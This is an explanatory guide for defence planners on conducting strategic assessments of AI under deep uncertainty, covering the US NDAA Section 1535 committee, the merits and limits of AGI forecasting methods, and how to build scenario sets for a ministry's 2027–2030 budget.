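# How to run a strategic assessment of artificial intelligence when its future course is uncertain

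## What a strategic assessment of AI is and who needs one

A strategic assessment is a structured judgement of what a development, such as a rival's new submarine, the loss of an ally or a new technology, could mean for a state's security. Governments use these assessments to inform decisions about strategy, forces and money. An assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) is usually for a defence minister or a head of government, and sometimes for a legislature that wants the ministry to look beyond next year's budget. They need it to help decide what to buy, which networks to protect, how many people to train, and how much money to hold back in case the technology develops in a way nobody planned for.

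In the United States, both Congress and the president have ordered work of this kind. Congress did so in December 2025 through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials to study advanced AI. In October 2026, President Trump created a government-wide "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The force set up a risk study at its first meeting, according to Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). The force's remit covers consumers, infrastructure providers and religious organizations, so the Pentagon committee is the closer model for a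 defence planner.

### Estimates, tests and strategies

Officials produce several other kinds of document about AI that are easily mistaken for a strategic assessment. One is the intelligence estimate, a judgement of what a rival has, what it is building and what its leaders intend. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks sent the Pentagon questions for the new committee, many of which call for this kind of judgement. In the letter, which the Office of Senator Jim Banks published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), he asked who matters most to China's AI development, how well the United States can predict a Chinese model's abilities before its release, and which signs (power, cooling, chip deliveries) might reveal a secret data centre. Even if the intelligence agencies answered all these questions, the Pentagon would still have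 no view on what to change in its own forces. Banks saw this, and wanted the committee to set the questions for the agencies and then make sure that the answers informed investments and tactics.

A test of a single AI model shows engineers whether it works well and safely enough for a given use. The U.S. Congress also ordered such tests in its *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*, which requires the defense secretary to assess every major AI system in the department against one standard framework. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note in *The NDAA* that the framework is not due until June 2027 and the assessments not until January 2028, while developers release new leading models many times a year. A planner who waited for the results would learn in 2028 how well the models of 2027 had worked. Even perfect results would not show what a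 rival could do with a similar model, or how the force would cope if the supplier withdrew the tested model.

In a strategy document, leaders announce what they have chosen to do. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, describes one example, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's "AI Acceleration Strategy" of January 2026. Kraus says the strategy aims for an "AI-first" fighting force, and quotes its instruction to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people intend.) Hegseth may be right, but someone has to weigh the two risks before reaching that conclusion, and a strategic assessment is where that is done. Staff who start the assessment after a leader has announced the conclusion will find it hard to report a different one.

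### Net assessment

In a net assessment, analysts compare rivals' strengths and weaknesses, and the trends in each. President Nixon created the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment in 1973 to do this looking 20 to 30 years ahead. Its first director, Andrew Marshall, who held the post until 2015, came to government from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Analysts there had developed methods for studying the long competition between the United States and the Soviet Union, according to RUSI's *Episode 6*, a British podcast on Marshall's career.

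On 13 March 2025 Hegseth ordered the office closed, its staff reassigned and its contracts cancelled, in a memo that Breaking Defense (2025) obtained. His spokesman promised a replacement in line with the department's priorities, Bertuca (2025) reported in *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, and in October 2025 Hegseth restored the office with a smaller budget. The old office had cost $10 million to $20 million a year, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025), or at most one dollar in every 42,500 of the Pentagon's $850 billion budget. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, defended the office and credited its dozen or so staff with foreseeing the return of great-power competition and China's military challenge decades early. That is impressive, but successes chosen by an office's defenders are weak evidence of how often it was right.

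An AI planner can borrow the habit of looking at both sides but will need more than that, because long-term comparisons suit things that change slowly and that outsiders can count, such as shipyards or populations. AI could also do harm without a rival being involved, for instance through a hidden fault in a model that the whole force relies on.

### Why AI puts planners under deep uncertainty

Planners face deep uncertainty when experts cannot agree on how a system works, how likely different outcomes are, or how to value those outcomes. A navy estimating how often a ship's engine will fail does not face deep uncertainty, because engineers who read its long maintenance records will arrive at similar odds. With AI, experts disagree on all three questions, and much of the disagreement comes from four features of the technology.

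AI is changing fast, but as Banks wrote in his letter, "We do not know if this progress will occur rapidly or slowly." He recalled that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had surprised much of the American national security community the year before, and he asked whether AI systems could become so good at AI research that they speed up their own improvement. Past rates of progress are little help in predicting whether such a loop will start, which is one reason forecasters' dates differ so widely.

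Private firms build the leading AI systems on their own schedules. In September 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI official, said that up to 2 million people a week were using the department's AI platform, GenAI.mil, and that perhaps 80,000 people in the whole department had used AI before its launch. In the same remarks, reported in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, he spoke of harnessing the "commercial dominance" of American AI companies. Eleven days earlier Dario Amodei, the head of one of those companies, Anthropic, had called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI had backed calls to slow down. Stanley rejected the idea. Whether or not development slows, defence planners will have to work with a pace they do not set. They also cannot take access to the systems for granted. Basumallik and colleagues recall that the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over contract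 terms in February 2026.

AI is also a general-purpose technology. In the 2026 act alone, Kraus found provisions on AI for vehicle maintenance, supply chains, financial audits and logistics. One better model can therefore change dozens of activities at once. Experts who agree about what the model can do may still disagree about its value, for example about how many hours saved in a repair shop would make up for one new weakness in a command network.

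Much of the debate is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI able to do most economically valuable mental work at or above human level, but definitions of the term differ. Congress used it in Section 1535 without defining it. Kraus notes that an earlier version of the bill defined AGI as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* instead uses IBM's definition, which covers any task. A system that outperforms people at most tasks but fails badly at a few would be AGI under the earlier bill's definition but not under IBM's.

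The labels also change. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a July bill for a very similar committee, used the name "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee"; by December this had become the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee". Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that Trump has since directed the federal government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which some experts consider more aspirational than accurate. This matters to a planner because two experts who give different dates for AGI may disagree about what will happen, or only about what "AGI" means. It is safer to ask them when a system will be able to do a particular task, and how reliably.

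### The four stages

A planner in this position usually describes several possible futures, called scenarios, and takes each through the same stages of assessment, because preparing only for the most likely one is not enough. Four stages in sequence are workable, though this order is used for convenience and is not official doctrine.

Before anyone chooses a technology or programme, planners carry out a *needs assessment* to work out what the state must be able to do. They list the capabilities it needs, such as cutting off a compromised network while orders still reach the troops, and set a minimum standard for each. The people who do the *capabilities assessment* use that list to decide where to look. They establish what AI systems, rivals and the state's own institutions can do now and could do later, then pass on the gaps, which are the needs that the state could not meet in at least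 one scenario.

In the *risk assessment*, planners judge whether a gap is dangerous. They ask what could go wrong because of it, how badly, and how exposed the state is, including through its own choices. For example, a force that has thrown away its paper maps is more exposed to a software failure than one that kept them. The *effects assessment* is broader and covers what AI would change, for better or worse, in war, deterrence, the economy and the balance of power. Ministers can then weigh both the harms and the gains when they decide what to do and when to reassess.

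Listing needs first guards against a common mistake, because a ministry that begins with what AI can do tends to decide that it needs whatever is on sale. Planners sometimes have to revise the list later. If the effects assessment suggests that a rival's AI would cut the warning before an attack from days to hours, they have to rewrite the list of needs.

### Section 1535 as a real commission

Congress divided the work differently, into six duties. The table matches each duty in Section 1535 to the stage it calls for.

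| Duty of the committee | Stage |
|---|---|
| 1. Form a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any now in existence, up to AGI, and for limiting its risks | Choice of actions, resting on all four stages |
| 2. Analyse where AI models and the technologies behind them are heading, over several time spans | Capabilities (AI systems) |
| 3. Assess where adversaries may go with AI in technology, operations and doctrine, including any pursuit of AGI | Capabilities (rivals) |
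| 4. Analyse what putting advanced AI into the Pentagon's own networks would do to operations and to future commanders | Effects, with some capabilities (own institutions) |
| 5. Develop a strategy for adoption and oversight, with guardrails, human override, resource requirements and measurable goals | Choice of actions, with fragments of needs and effects |
| 6. Analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and develop options to counter it | Risk, then choice of actions |

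The committee's duties cover three of the stages well, but none is devoted to the needs assessment. The fifth duty comes closest, because it requires the committee to consider whether people can override an AI system and how commanders keep oversight of their missions. An armed force needs both abilities whatever it buys. The "resource requirements" in the same duty are the money, staff and infrastructure that AI would take once the department has decided to use it, so they are not needs in this wider sense. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarises the section as shaping strategy, analysing the technology and its effects, and identifying resource requirements, and it also leaves out the wider needs. Planners who receive a similar commission would do well to add a needs assessment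 themselves.

The committee's membership is strong on paper. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it, and the other members include the services' second-ranking officers and the comptroller, who manages the budget. The committee had to be set up by 1 April 2026 and must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must send Congress a report by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee ends on 31 December 2027.

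Basumallik and colleagues think the group may meet only three or four times before its report is due. Congress gave it no dedicated staff or budget, so they expect its busy members to be tempted to delegate the work to subordinates, who could write a passable report and leave the hard disagreements for later. The old Office of Net Assessment was small, but it had people who thought about the future full-time. Staff are also scarce in this field. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

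Little is publicly known about the committee's progress. Banks asked in March 2026 for a staff briefing within 60 days. On 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues could find no public material showing whether the committee existed or had met. The Pentagon doesn't have to announce either event, so both could have happened without a public record, and the first solid evidence may be the committee's report. The president's task force also has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *Белият дом дава 120 дни на специалисти да докладват за рисковете*, in which the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa summarises a Wall Street Journal story. If the 120 days began in October, that report would be due in February 2027. Emil Michael, one of the task force's leaders, also has a seat on the Pentagon committee because he is under secretary for research and engineering. This may help the two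 bodies avoid contradicting each other, or it may leave him less time for both.

### A ministry with a fixed budget

Most states that need such an assessment are very different from the United States. One hypothetical example is a mid-sized ally with competent armed forces and no leading AI developer of its own. Its defence ministry has a fixed budget for 2027–2030 and three proposals for dividing it.

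- **Option A** is fast adoption. The ministry buys AI tools from foreign firms and puts them into planning, logistics and intelligence as quickly as it can.
- **Option B** is hardening. It spends on securing its networks and on keeping manual fallbacks, so that staff can still move supplies and pass orders when the software fails or an enemy gets into it.
- **Option C** is a staged mix: some adoption, some hardening, and a reserve that the ministry releases later, when it knows more.

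How good each option looks depends on how AI develops. If AI improves quickly and proves reliable, A looks far-sighted and B looks like money spent on past needs. If progress stalls, or if attackers gain more from AI than defenders do, B looks wise. C will probably never look brilliant, and money held in reserve until 2029 can't be used to train anyone in 2027.

The minister's first instinct is to ask the planners how powerful AI will be by 2030. They could not answer that even after three years of work, so they write down a different question and ask the minister to sign it. They ask which division of the budget would leave the country acceptably safe whether AI advances quickly or slowly, and which spending the ministry could still change in 2028 if it turned out to be wrong.

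## What forecasts of AI can and cannot tell a planner

When the minister asked how powerful AI will be by 2030, he or she wanted a forecast, a statement of what will happen or how probable it is. The question that the planners wrote down instead calls for scenarios, which are used to test a plan, not to predict events. "There is a 30% chance that a rival will run its supply depots without staff by 2029" is a forecast. If a forecaster gives 30% to a hundred such events, about thirty should happen. "Suppose that a rival runs its supply depots without staff by 2029" is the start of a scenario. The scenario is useful if it helps the ministry find a weakness in its plans, even if the rival's depots stay fully staffed.

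*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, reviews the main forecasting methods and concludes that none can supply a dependable date for AGI. Language models drafted most of the text. The researchers supplied the outline, reviewed the drafts and checked every reference, because the models had sometimes cited papers that did not exist.

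Sarma and colleagues made at least one slip, which was to define "high-level machine intelligence" inconsistently. In their summary it means machines that outperform people at every task, but in a later chapter it means machines that can do most jobs as well as a typical person, a much lower standard. The survey behind their best-known date used the first, stricter definition.

### Asking the experts

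The simplest way to get a forecast is to ask the people who build AI. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys AI researchers and calculates the year by which the typical respondent sees a 50% chance of a given milestone. For machines that outperform people at every task, that year was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

The wording of a question can change a forecast more than a year of news does. In the 2023 survey, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later than the median date for machines that outperform people at every task. Sarma and colleagues think that part of this gap is real, because automation also requires firms to adopt the technology. But they also cite it as an example of a framing effect, in which people give very different answers to similar questions that are worded differently.

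Experts also have a poor record on this subject. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 past predictions about AI. They could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from older predictions that had already failed. Forecasters in that study tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year it was. The 2047 date was 24 years ahead when the researchers gave it, so it fits the pattern. Nobody can tell from the survey alone whether that is a coincidence.

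The Forecasting Research Institute questions the same panel repeatedly, so a change in the median is more likely to mean that people have changed their minds. In June 2026 it reported a median date for AGI of 2050 among its experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The institute counts AI as AGI only if it is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that had mastered all but a few office jobs would not count, though it would already have transformed the work of a defence ministry.

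### Forecasting platforms

Anyone can submit a forecast on the website Metaculus and revise it as news comes in. The site combines the forecasts and scores forecasters once the outcome is known. Prediction markets let people trade on outcomes instead. Forecasts on these platforms reflect news much sooner than an annual survey does. Metaculus has a good record on short, well-specified questions.

The median forecast for AGI among Metaculus users was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. These users were forecasting something slightly different from the survey respondents. Metaculus needs questions that can eventually be settled, so it replaces the broad idea of AGI with a list of specific tests. Sarma and colleagues point out that a narrower definition is easier to meet, which probably makes the platform's dates earlier than those from surveys. Dates also vary with the definition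 within Metaculus. In July 2026, its users gave August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032, about four years later, for the "first general AI system".

A good record on short-term questions may also mean little for a question that will stay open for decades. Prediction markets on such questions attract few traders, because someone who is right about 2045 isn't paid until 2045, and a rich investor in AI companies could shift the price in such a small market. Debate doesn't necessarily produce agreement either. In a tournament on existential risk, superforecasters and specialists debated for months and still disagreed substantially about the dangers of AI.

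### Adding up computing power

Other forecasters build models, the best known of which is Ajeya Cotra's "Biological Anchors", from 2020. Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system with human-level abilities, using comparisons such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime. She then projected how much computation a developer could afford in each future year, given trends in spending, hardware prices and the efficiency of algorithms. In the model, human-level AI becomes likely around the time a developer can afford the computation required to train it.

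Cotra's median date for "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, was about 2050 in 2020 and about 2040 in her 2022 update. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, leaves out the biology and estimates the required computation from how models have improved with size. In March 2026 its median was around 2033.

A critic can dispute each estimate in such a model, which is impossible with a survey answer, but some of the estimates are little better than guesses. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by factors of ten, a hundred or more. How much this matters depends on how fast computing power grows, which is also uncertain. According to Sarma and colleagues, the computation used to train leading models has grown at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, developers would make up for a thousandfold underestimate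 of the requirement in about five years. If growth slowed to 40% a year, they would need about twenty. A forecast based on the brain can therefore depend mostly on how long investors keep paying for bigger data centres.

More fundamentally, Cotra had to assume that a brain's worth of computation is enough to produce brain-like abilities, and no one has shown that it is. No independent group has systematically replicated her model either.

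### Extending a trend

The remaining method is to measure what AI systems can do, plot the results and extend the line. This method starts from evidence, but the tests it relies on quickly become less useful. MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, was meant to be hard when researchers introduced it in 2020. GPT-3 scored about 43% that year, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and human experts score around 90%. Leading models then scored so close together near the top that the test could no longer distinguish between them.

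Developers can also train for a test, deliberately or by accident, if its questions have leaked into the training data. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed an answer option from MMLU questions and GPT-4 correctly guessed the missing text 57% of the time. They had more hope for FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems that its designers intended to last far longer. By September 2026 Epoch AI, which runs it, had declared the hardest tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

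METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure called the "time horizon", which has no maximum score. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon of leading systems doubled about every seven months. Newer estimates of the doubling time, including one that the UK AI Security Institute published in May 2026, are closer to four months. The difference between these rates has large consequences for planning.

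### Four months or seven

Suppose that the leading system in March 2026 had a time horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, and that a planner wants to know where the trend leads by December 2028, 33 months later. The calculation is:

horizon in December 2028 = 16 hours × 2^(33 ÷ doubling time in months)

| Doubling time | Doublings in 33 months | Time horizon in December 2028 | As one person's full-time work |
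|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8.25 | about 4,900 hours | more than two years |
| 7 months | 4.7 | about 420 hours | about ten weeks |

If two analysts disagree only about whether the doubling time is four months or seven, their forecasts of how much work AI systems will be able to do can differ by a factor of about twelve. One expects systems that can do a small team's year-long project, while the other expects systems that can do three months of one employee's work.

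The two trends give much closer forecasts over a shorter period. By March 2027, after 12 months, the faster trend gives 128 hours and the slower one about 52, a ratio of about 2.5. That ratio then doubles roughly every nine months. An error in the growth rate that would make a forecast for the end of the decade useless can therefore still leave a forecast for next year usable.

The planner can also ask when each trend reaches 4,900 hours. The faster trend reaches that length in December 2028 and the slower one around the end of 2030, so the twelvefold dispute about size is a two-year dispute about timing. The timing is more useful to a ministry with a budget for 2027–2030. If either trend continues, such systems will exist by about the end of the budget period, and the analysts disagree about whether the ministry will have two years to adjust to them or none.

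Neither trend has to continue, and the starting value is also uncertain. METR put the best system it evaluated in March 2026 at "at least" 16 hours, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If the true value was 32 hours, both results in the table would double, but that alone would make the dates only four to seven months earlier. The greater difficulty is that analysts need good recent measurements to tell a four-month doubling time from a seven-month one, and the measurements are worst for recent systems.

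### How the dates have moved

The table compares dates for human-level AI, or something like it, from forecasters who have published more than one.

| Who | What has to happen | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 (in 2022) | 2047 (in 2023) |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Full automation of labour | 2164 (in 2022) | 2116 (in 2023) |
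| Metaculus users | AI passes the platform's own set of tests | about 2070 (in 2020) | about 2033 (in early 2026) |
| Ajeya Cotra | AI changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution | about 2050 (in 2020) | about 2040 (in 2022) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project) | AI matches the best human experts at virtually all mental tasks | about 2027 (in 2025) | about 2030 (by early 2026) |

Only Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and improves very quickly, moved his date later. Sarma and colleagues think the difference between 2027 and 2030 matters little in practice compared with the general shift away from dates around 2050. That is reasonable for a government setting policy for a generation, but the ministry's budget runs from 2027 to 2030, so the difference covers its whole planning period.

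Agreement among forecasters is weaker evidence than it appears. They read the same news, use the same models and often know each other, so they can all make the same mistake.

Short-term forecasts provide a better test, because some can already be checked. Between 2021 and 2023, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts of AI test scores with the results. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and the scores were at the extreme high end of what they had thought possible. Machine learning researchers did better in the second year, but the superforecasters again guessed too low.

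By contrast, people have overestimated AI's usefulness. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools from early 2025, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now old, and the figure may no longer hold. The trial still shows why a ministry should not estimate the gains from adopting AI by asking staff how much time they think it saves them.

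Forecasts of AI can refer to different stages of its arrival. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from its use in ordinary work and from its effects on the economy or the balance of power. American factories took two to four decades to turn electricity into higher productivity. An AI researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. A planner worried about a rival's secret cyber weapon should look at the first stage, because one working copy may be enough. But if the plan relies on AI to reduce the number of supply clerks, the planner has to wait until AI is used in ordinary work.

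Experts who agree on what "AGI" means and look at the same data still disagree about whether bigger versions of today's models would be enough for AGI, how fast organisations would adopt such systems, and whether AI systems that do AI research would make progress accelerate rapidly. Sarma and colleagues expect these disputes to continue until events settle them, and a ministry has to pass its budget before then.

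### The case for planning without prediction

In *Driving in the Dark*, Danzig (2011) argued that defence planners should expect their long-term predictions to fail and plan accordingly. CNAS (2011) published the report while Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, chaired its board.

He objected to a habit that critics call "predict-then-act", in which planners picture a future, work out what forces it would demand, and then buy those forces. If the picture is wrong, so are the requirements and purchases based on it. For example, the Pentagon designed armoured vehicles to fight the Soviet army and then sent them to Iraq and Afghanistan. There the Abrams tank burned more fuel than the supply system could easily deliver, and roadside bombs exposed weaknesses that would have mattered less against the Soviet army.

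Danzig does not think better methods would solve the problem. Long-term security depends on technology, economics, domestic politics and opponents' decisions, and small accidents can change all of these. He suggests that a badly designed ballot paper in one Florida county may have decided the 2000 American presidential election, and therefore whether the United States invaded Iraq. He also compares security forecasting with the stock market, where clever people with excellent data and strong incentives rarely beat the average for long. Intelligence analysts have worse data, and some of the people they study are trying to deceive them.

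The timing of events is especially hard to predict. Investors had discussed the possibility of a great European war for decades before the First World War, but they did not foresee when it would start. Bond prices did not fall significantly in the weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. A minister who asks how powerful AI will be by 2030 is also asking about timing.

*Strategic Positioning in Tactical Scenario Planning* (Whitacre, Abbass and colleagues, 2009), a paper on defence planning, raises the further objection that even the most probable future is unlikely when many are possible. Suppose the future depends on five independent yes-or-no questions, and planners know the likelier answer to each, with a probability of 60%. The chance that all five likelier answers are correct is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. This is the most probable combination, but a ministry that prepared only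 for it would have about a 92% chance of preparing for the wrong future.

Danzig was mainly concerned with equipment that the Pentagon expects to use for twenty years or more, but his argument probably applies to a four-year budget too, because AI can change a lot in that time. If time horizons kept doubling every four to seven months, they would double between seven and twelve times from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030.

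### What forecasts are still good for

Danzig makes a strong case against relying on a single long-term prediction, but a weaker one against forecasting in general, which he accepts is sometimes necessary. He relies on a study in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 experts more than 27,000 questions about politics and economics, and found that they did little better than crude methods such as extending past trends. This doesn't show that simple trends are useless. A planner could just as well conclude that a trend line is a decent guide to next year and that an expert's confident forecast adds little to it.

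AI forecasts also contain some information that is more robust than the dates they give. Sarma and colleagues rate the trend in computing power, the scale of investment and the general shift towards earlier dates as highly robust signals. They give a medium rating to the observed link between larger models and better performance, and a low rating to specific dates and forecasts of economic impact. The ratings measure how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts the arrival of AGI.

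Even so, calling investment "highly robust" evidence is generous. Technology companies' budgets are good evidence of how much computing power will exist in two years, but much weaker evidence of what it will achieve. Large technology companies planned to spend more than $300 billion in 2025, much of it on AI infrastructure, which suggests they believe in the technology. But the companies spending the money are often the ones with the boldest forecasts, and some may be spending mainly because they fear falling behind a competitor.

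The other reply to Danzig is that no one can plan without prediction. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* makes this argument: "Every policy and strategy is a claim about how the future will transpire." A planner who refuses to state a probability still acts on an implicit one. Suppose that manual fallbacks for the ministry's supply system cost 20 million and would prevent losses of 200 million if the software failed badly. On average, the fallbacks are worth buying if the chance of such a failure is above 10%. A minister who considers only these costs and rejects the fallbacks is acting as if the chance is lower.

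Friedman (2014), in *War and Chance*, asks how probabilities can be useful in foreign policy if they are only subjective judgements. The example suggests one answer, since the ministry only needs to know whether the chance of a failure is above or below 10%. If its advisers' estimates run from 15% to 60%, they should all recommend the fallbacks despite their wide disagreement. If the estimates run from 2% to 40%, the disagreement affects the decision, and averaging the numbers would only hide it. The planners should then look for an option that they can defend at both ends of the range.

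### How scenarios can mislead

Scenarios avoid many of these problems because they don't need to come true, but they can distort judgement in another way. Consultants often recommend them as a cure for overconfidence. Clients imagine a wider range of futures than usual and write a full story about how each might come about. Tetlock tried the technique on his experts. Econlib (2006) presents the result as an exception to the main finding of Tetlock's book, *Expert Political Judgment*, that open-minded "foxes" predict better than "hedgehogs", who see everything through one theory.

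Tetlock found that scenario exercises could make experts more open-minded but less accurate. The experts raised their probabilities for one outcome after another, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. Those he called foxes, who drew on many ideas rather than one big theory, were especially vulnerable because they were good at imagining how each scenario might happen.

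Each detail added to a story makes it more vivid but less probable. "The supply software will fail badly by 2029" must be at least as likely as "a rival will corrupt a software update in 2028, and the supply software will fail badly by 2029". Many people find the longer version more convincing because they can picture it.

Much writing about AI takes the form of detailed stories, which planners can mistake for predictions. *The rise of the futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) describes policymakers who use fictional scenarios to make predictions about AI, which is what scenarios are worst at. A ministry can avoid this mistake fairly easily by collecting probabilities before the scenario exercise begins, from people who will not write the stories, and checking that the probabilities of competing outcomes add up to 100%.

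Scenarios are still useful for testing plans. When an interviewer for RAND asked Jim Mitre, one of its vice presidents, how AI would most plausibly develop over the next five years, he answered, "To be honest, I don't know." He still thought it prudent to prepare for AGI, because it is plausible and its consequences would be so great. That is a good reason to write a scenario about AGI, but not to spend the whole budget preparing for it. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can use the possibility of a catastrophe to justify almost any amount of spending on precautions. Danzig writes that scenarios are good for evaluating strategies but do not supply them, so someone still has to think of options worth testing.

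### Which questions deserve a forecast

A planner should ask for a forecast when two conditions hold: people can check the answer before the ministry commits money it cannot recover, and there is either a steady trend or forecasters with a good record on similar questions. If either condition fails and the answer could change the plan, the question belongs in a scenario. If no plausible answer would change the plan, the staff can leave the question alone.

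The minister's original question, how powerful AI will be in 2030, meets neither condition. The money will have been spent before anyone can check the answer, and no one has a record of answering such questions well. The planners therefore break the question into smaller ones.

| Question for the ministry | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How long a task will leading AI systems complete by the end of 2027? | Forecast, as a range | There is a trend, and the answer arrives while most of the budget is unspent |
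| What will the foreign firms charge for their AI tools next year? | Forecast | Past prices and current contracts give a starting point |
| How often will the supply software fail in its first year, with and without manual fallbacks? | Two forecasts | A trial can supply data, and the ministry's own choice affects the answer |
| Will AI systems take over most AI research before 2030? | Scenario | It has never happened, and experts with the same data disagree |
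| Will AI help attackers more than defenders by 2029? | Scenario | The answer decides between options A and B but may come too late |

The supply software needs two forecasts because a single probability would not help the minister choose. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments have made little use of forecasts partly because they cannot tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a particular decision would lower it to 10% or raise it to 30%.

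The planners send the first three questions to a small forecasting team, which will revise its answers every six months and keep a public score of its mistakes. They tell the minister that they will not give a date for AGI. For the last two questions, they start writing scenarios and agree not to assign probabilities to them.

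## Building a set of scenarios

The ministry's planners must turn two questions into scenarios: whether AI systems will take over most AI research before 2030, and whether AI will help attackers more than defenders by 2029. The hard part is writing a small set of scenarios that would lead the ministry to spend its money differently, and showing the minister that the staff did not simply pick the futures they found most exciting.

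### From the decision to the axes

The planners first establish which decision the scenarios must inform and the date on which the scenarios end. Here the decision is how to divide the budget, and the date is December 2030. The planners can then decide what to leave out. The British Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) for every department, so its scenarios cover wages, schools and friendships with chatbots. A defence ministry can drop most of that, although mass unemployment would affect its recruitment.

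Next they list the factors outside the ministry's control that could change how effective its spending is. GO-Science uses six: how capable AI becomes, how many companies and countries have the best systems, how secure those systems are, how widely people use them, how many workers they displace, and how far states cooperate. It deliberately left out anything the British government might do. A scenario that assumes the ministry has already secured its networks can't help anyone decide whether securing them is worth the cost.

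Factors that will hardly vary go into every scenario as background. GO-Science, for example, expects AI to keep improving and the United States and China to keep competing. But a factor that will probably stay the same still belongs with the uncertainties if a change in it would ruin the plan. GO-Science also expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI, but it sensibly included one scenario, out of five, in which many companies and countries compete at that level.

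The planners choose their scenario axes from the uncertain factors. Each axis has to matter to the decision, and it should be independent of the others, so that the planners can infer little about one from the value of another. In practice, the axes are only approximately independent. For example, GO-Science generally assumes that more capable AI will be more widely used, but concedes that law, habit or cost could prevent this.

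The ministry's question about attackers and defenders makes a poor axis because the answer depends partly on how well the ministry defends itself, which is what it is trying to decide. The planners instead use who has access to advanced AI, which affects the answer but is outside their control. If only a few firms have it, they can refuse to serve attackers, but they can also refuse to serve the ministry. The question about AI research is really about the pace of progress, so the planners use pace as the other axis.

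### Listing every combination

In morphological analysis, planners list every combination of values on their axes and then strike out the impossible ones. They multiply the number of values on each axis to count the combinations. Three axes with two values each give 2³ = 8 combinations, and five give 2⁵ = 32, but the number soon becomes unmanageable. GO-Science now has six axes and scores each from 1 to 5, which allows 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations.

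Nobody can read that many scenarios, so analysts check pairs of values for contradictions instead. Five two-valued axes can be paired in ten ways, each with four combinations of values, which makes 40 pairs to judge. Each contradictory pair removes eight of the 32 scenarios, because the other three axes can take any of 2³ combinations of values. Six five-valued axes give 375 pairs, which are tedious but possible to judge.

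GO-Science used this method to build its first set of scenarios in 2023, with help from more than 70 experts. They tested each outcome against every other, cut 32 combinations to 13, and voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

A combination should count as contradictory only if it is impossible, however surprising it seems. "Anyone can download the best AI system" and "one company controls all access to the best AI system" cannot both be true. But "AI is very capable" and "few organisations use it much" can both be true, and that may be one of the more important combinations for an armed force. A rival might adopt the new systems in months while the ministry's own purchasing rules delay its adoption for years.

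### Likelihood, severity or variety

Even 13 scenarios are too many, because taking each one through four stages of assessment would mean 52 pieces of work before anyone compared options A, B and C.

The most likely scenarios, which a minister will usually want to keep, tend to resemble each other and the present. Even the most probable combination of several uncertain developments is improbable, as the 8% in Whitacre and colleagues' argument showed. Ranking scenarios by likelihood also requires the forecasts that the planners have just decided they can't make.

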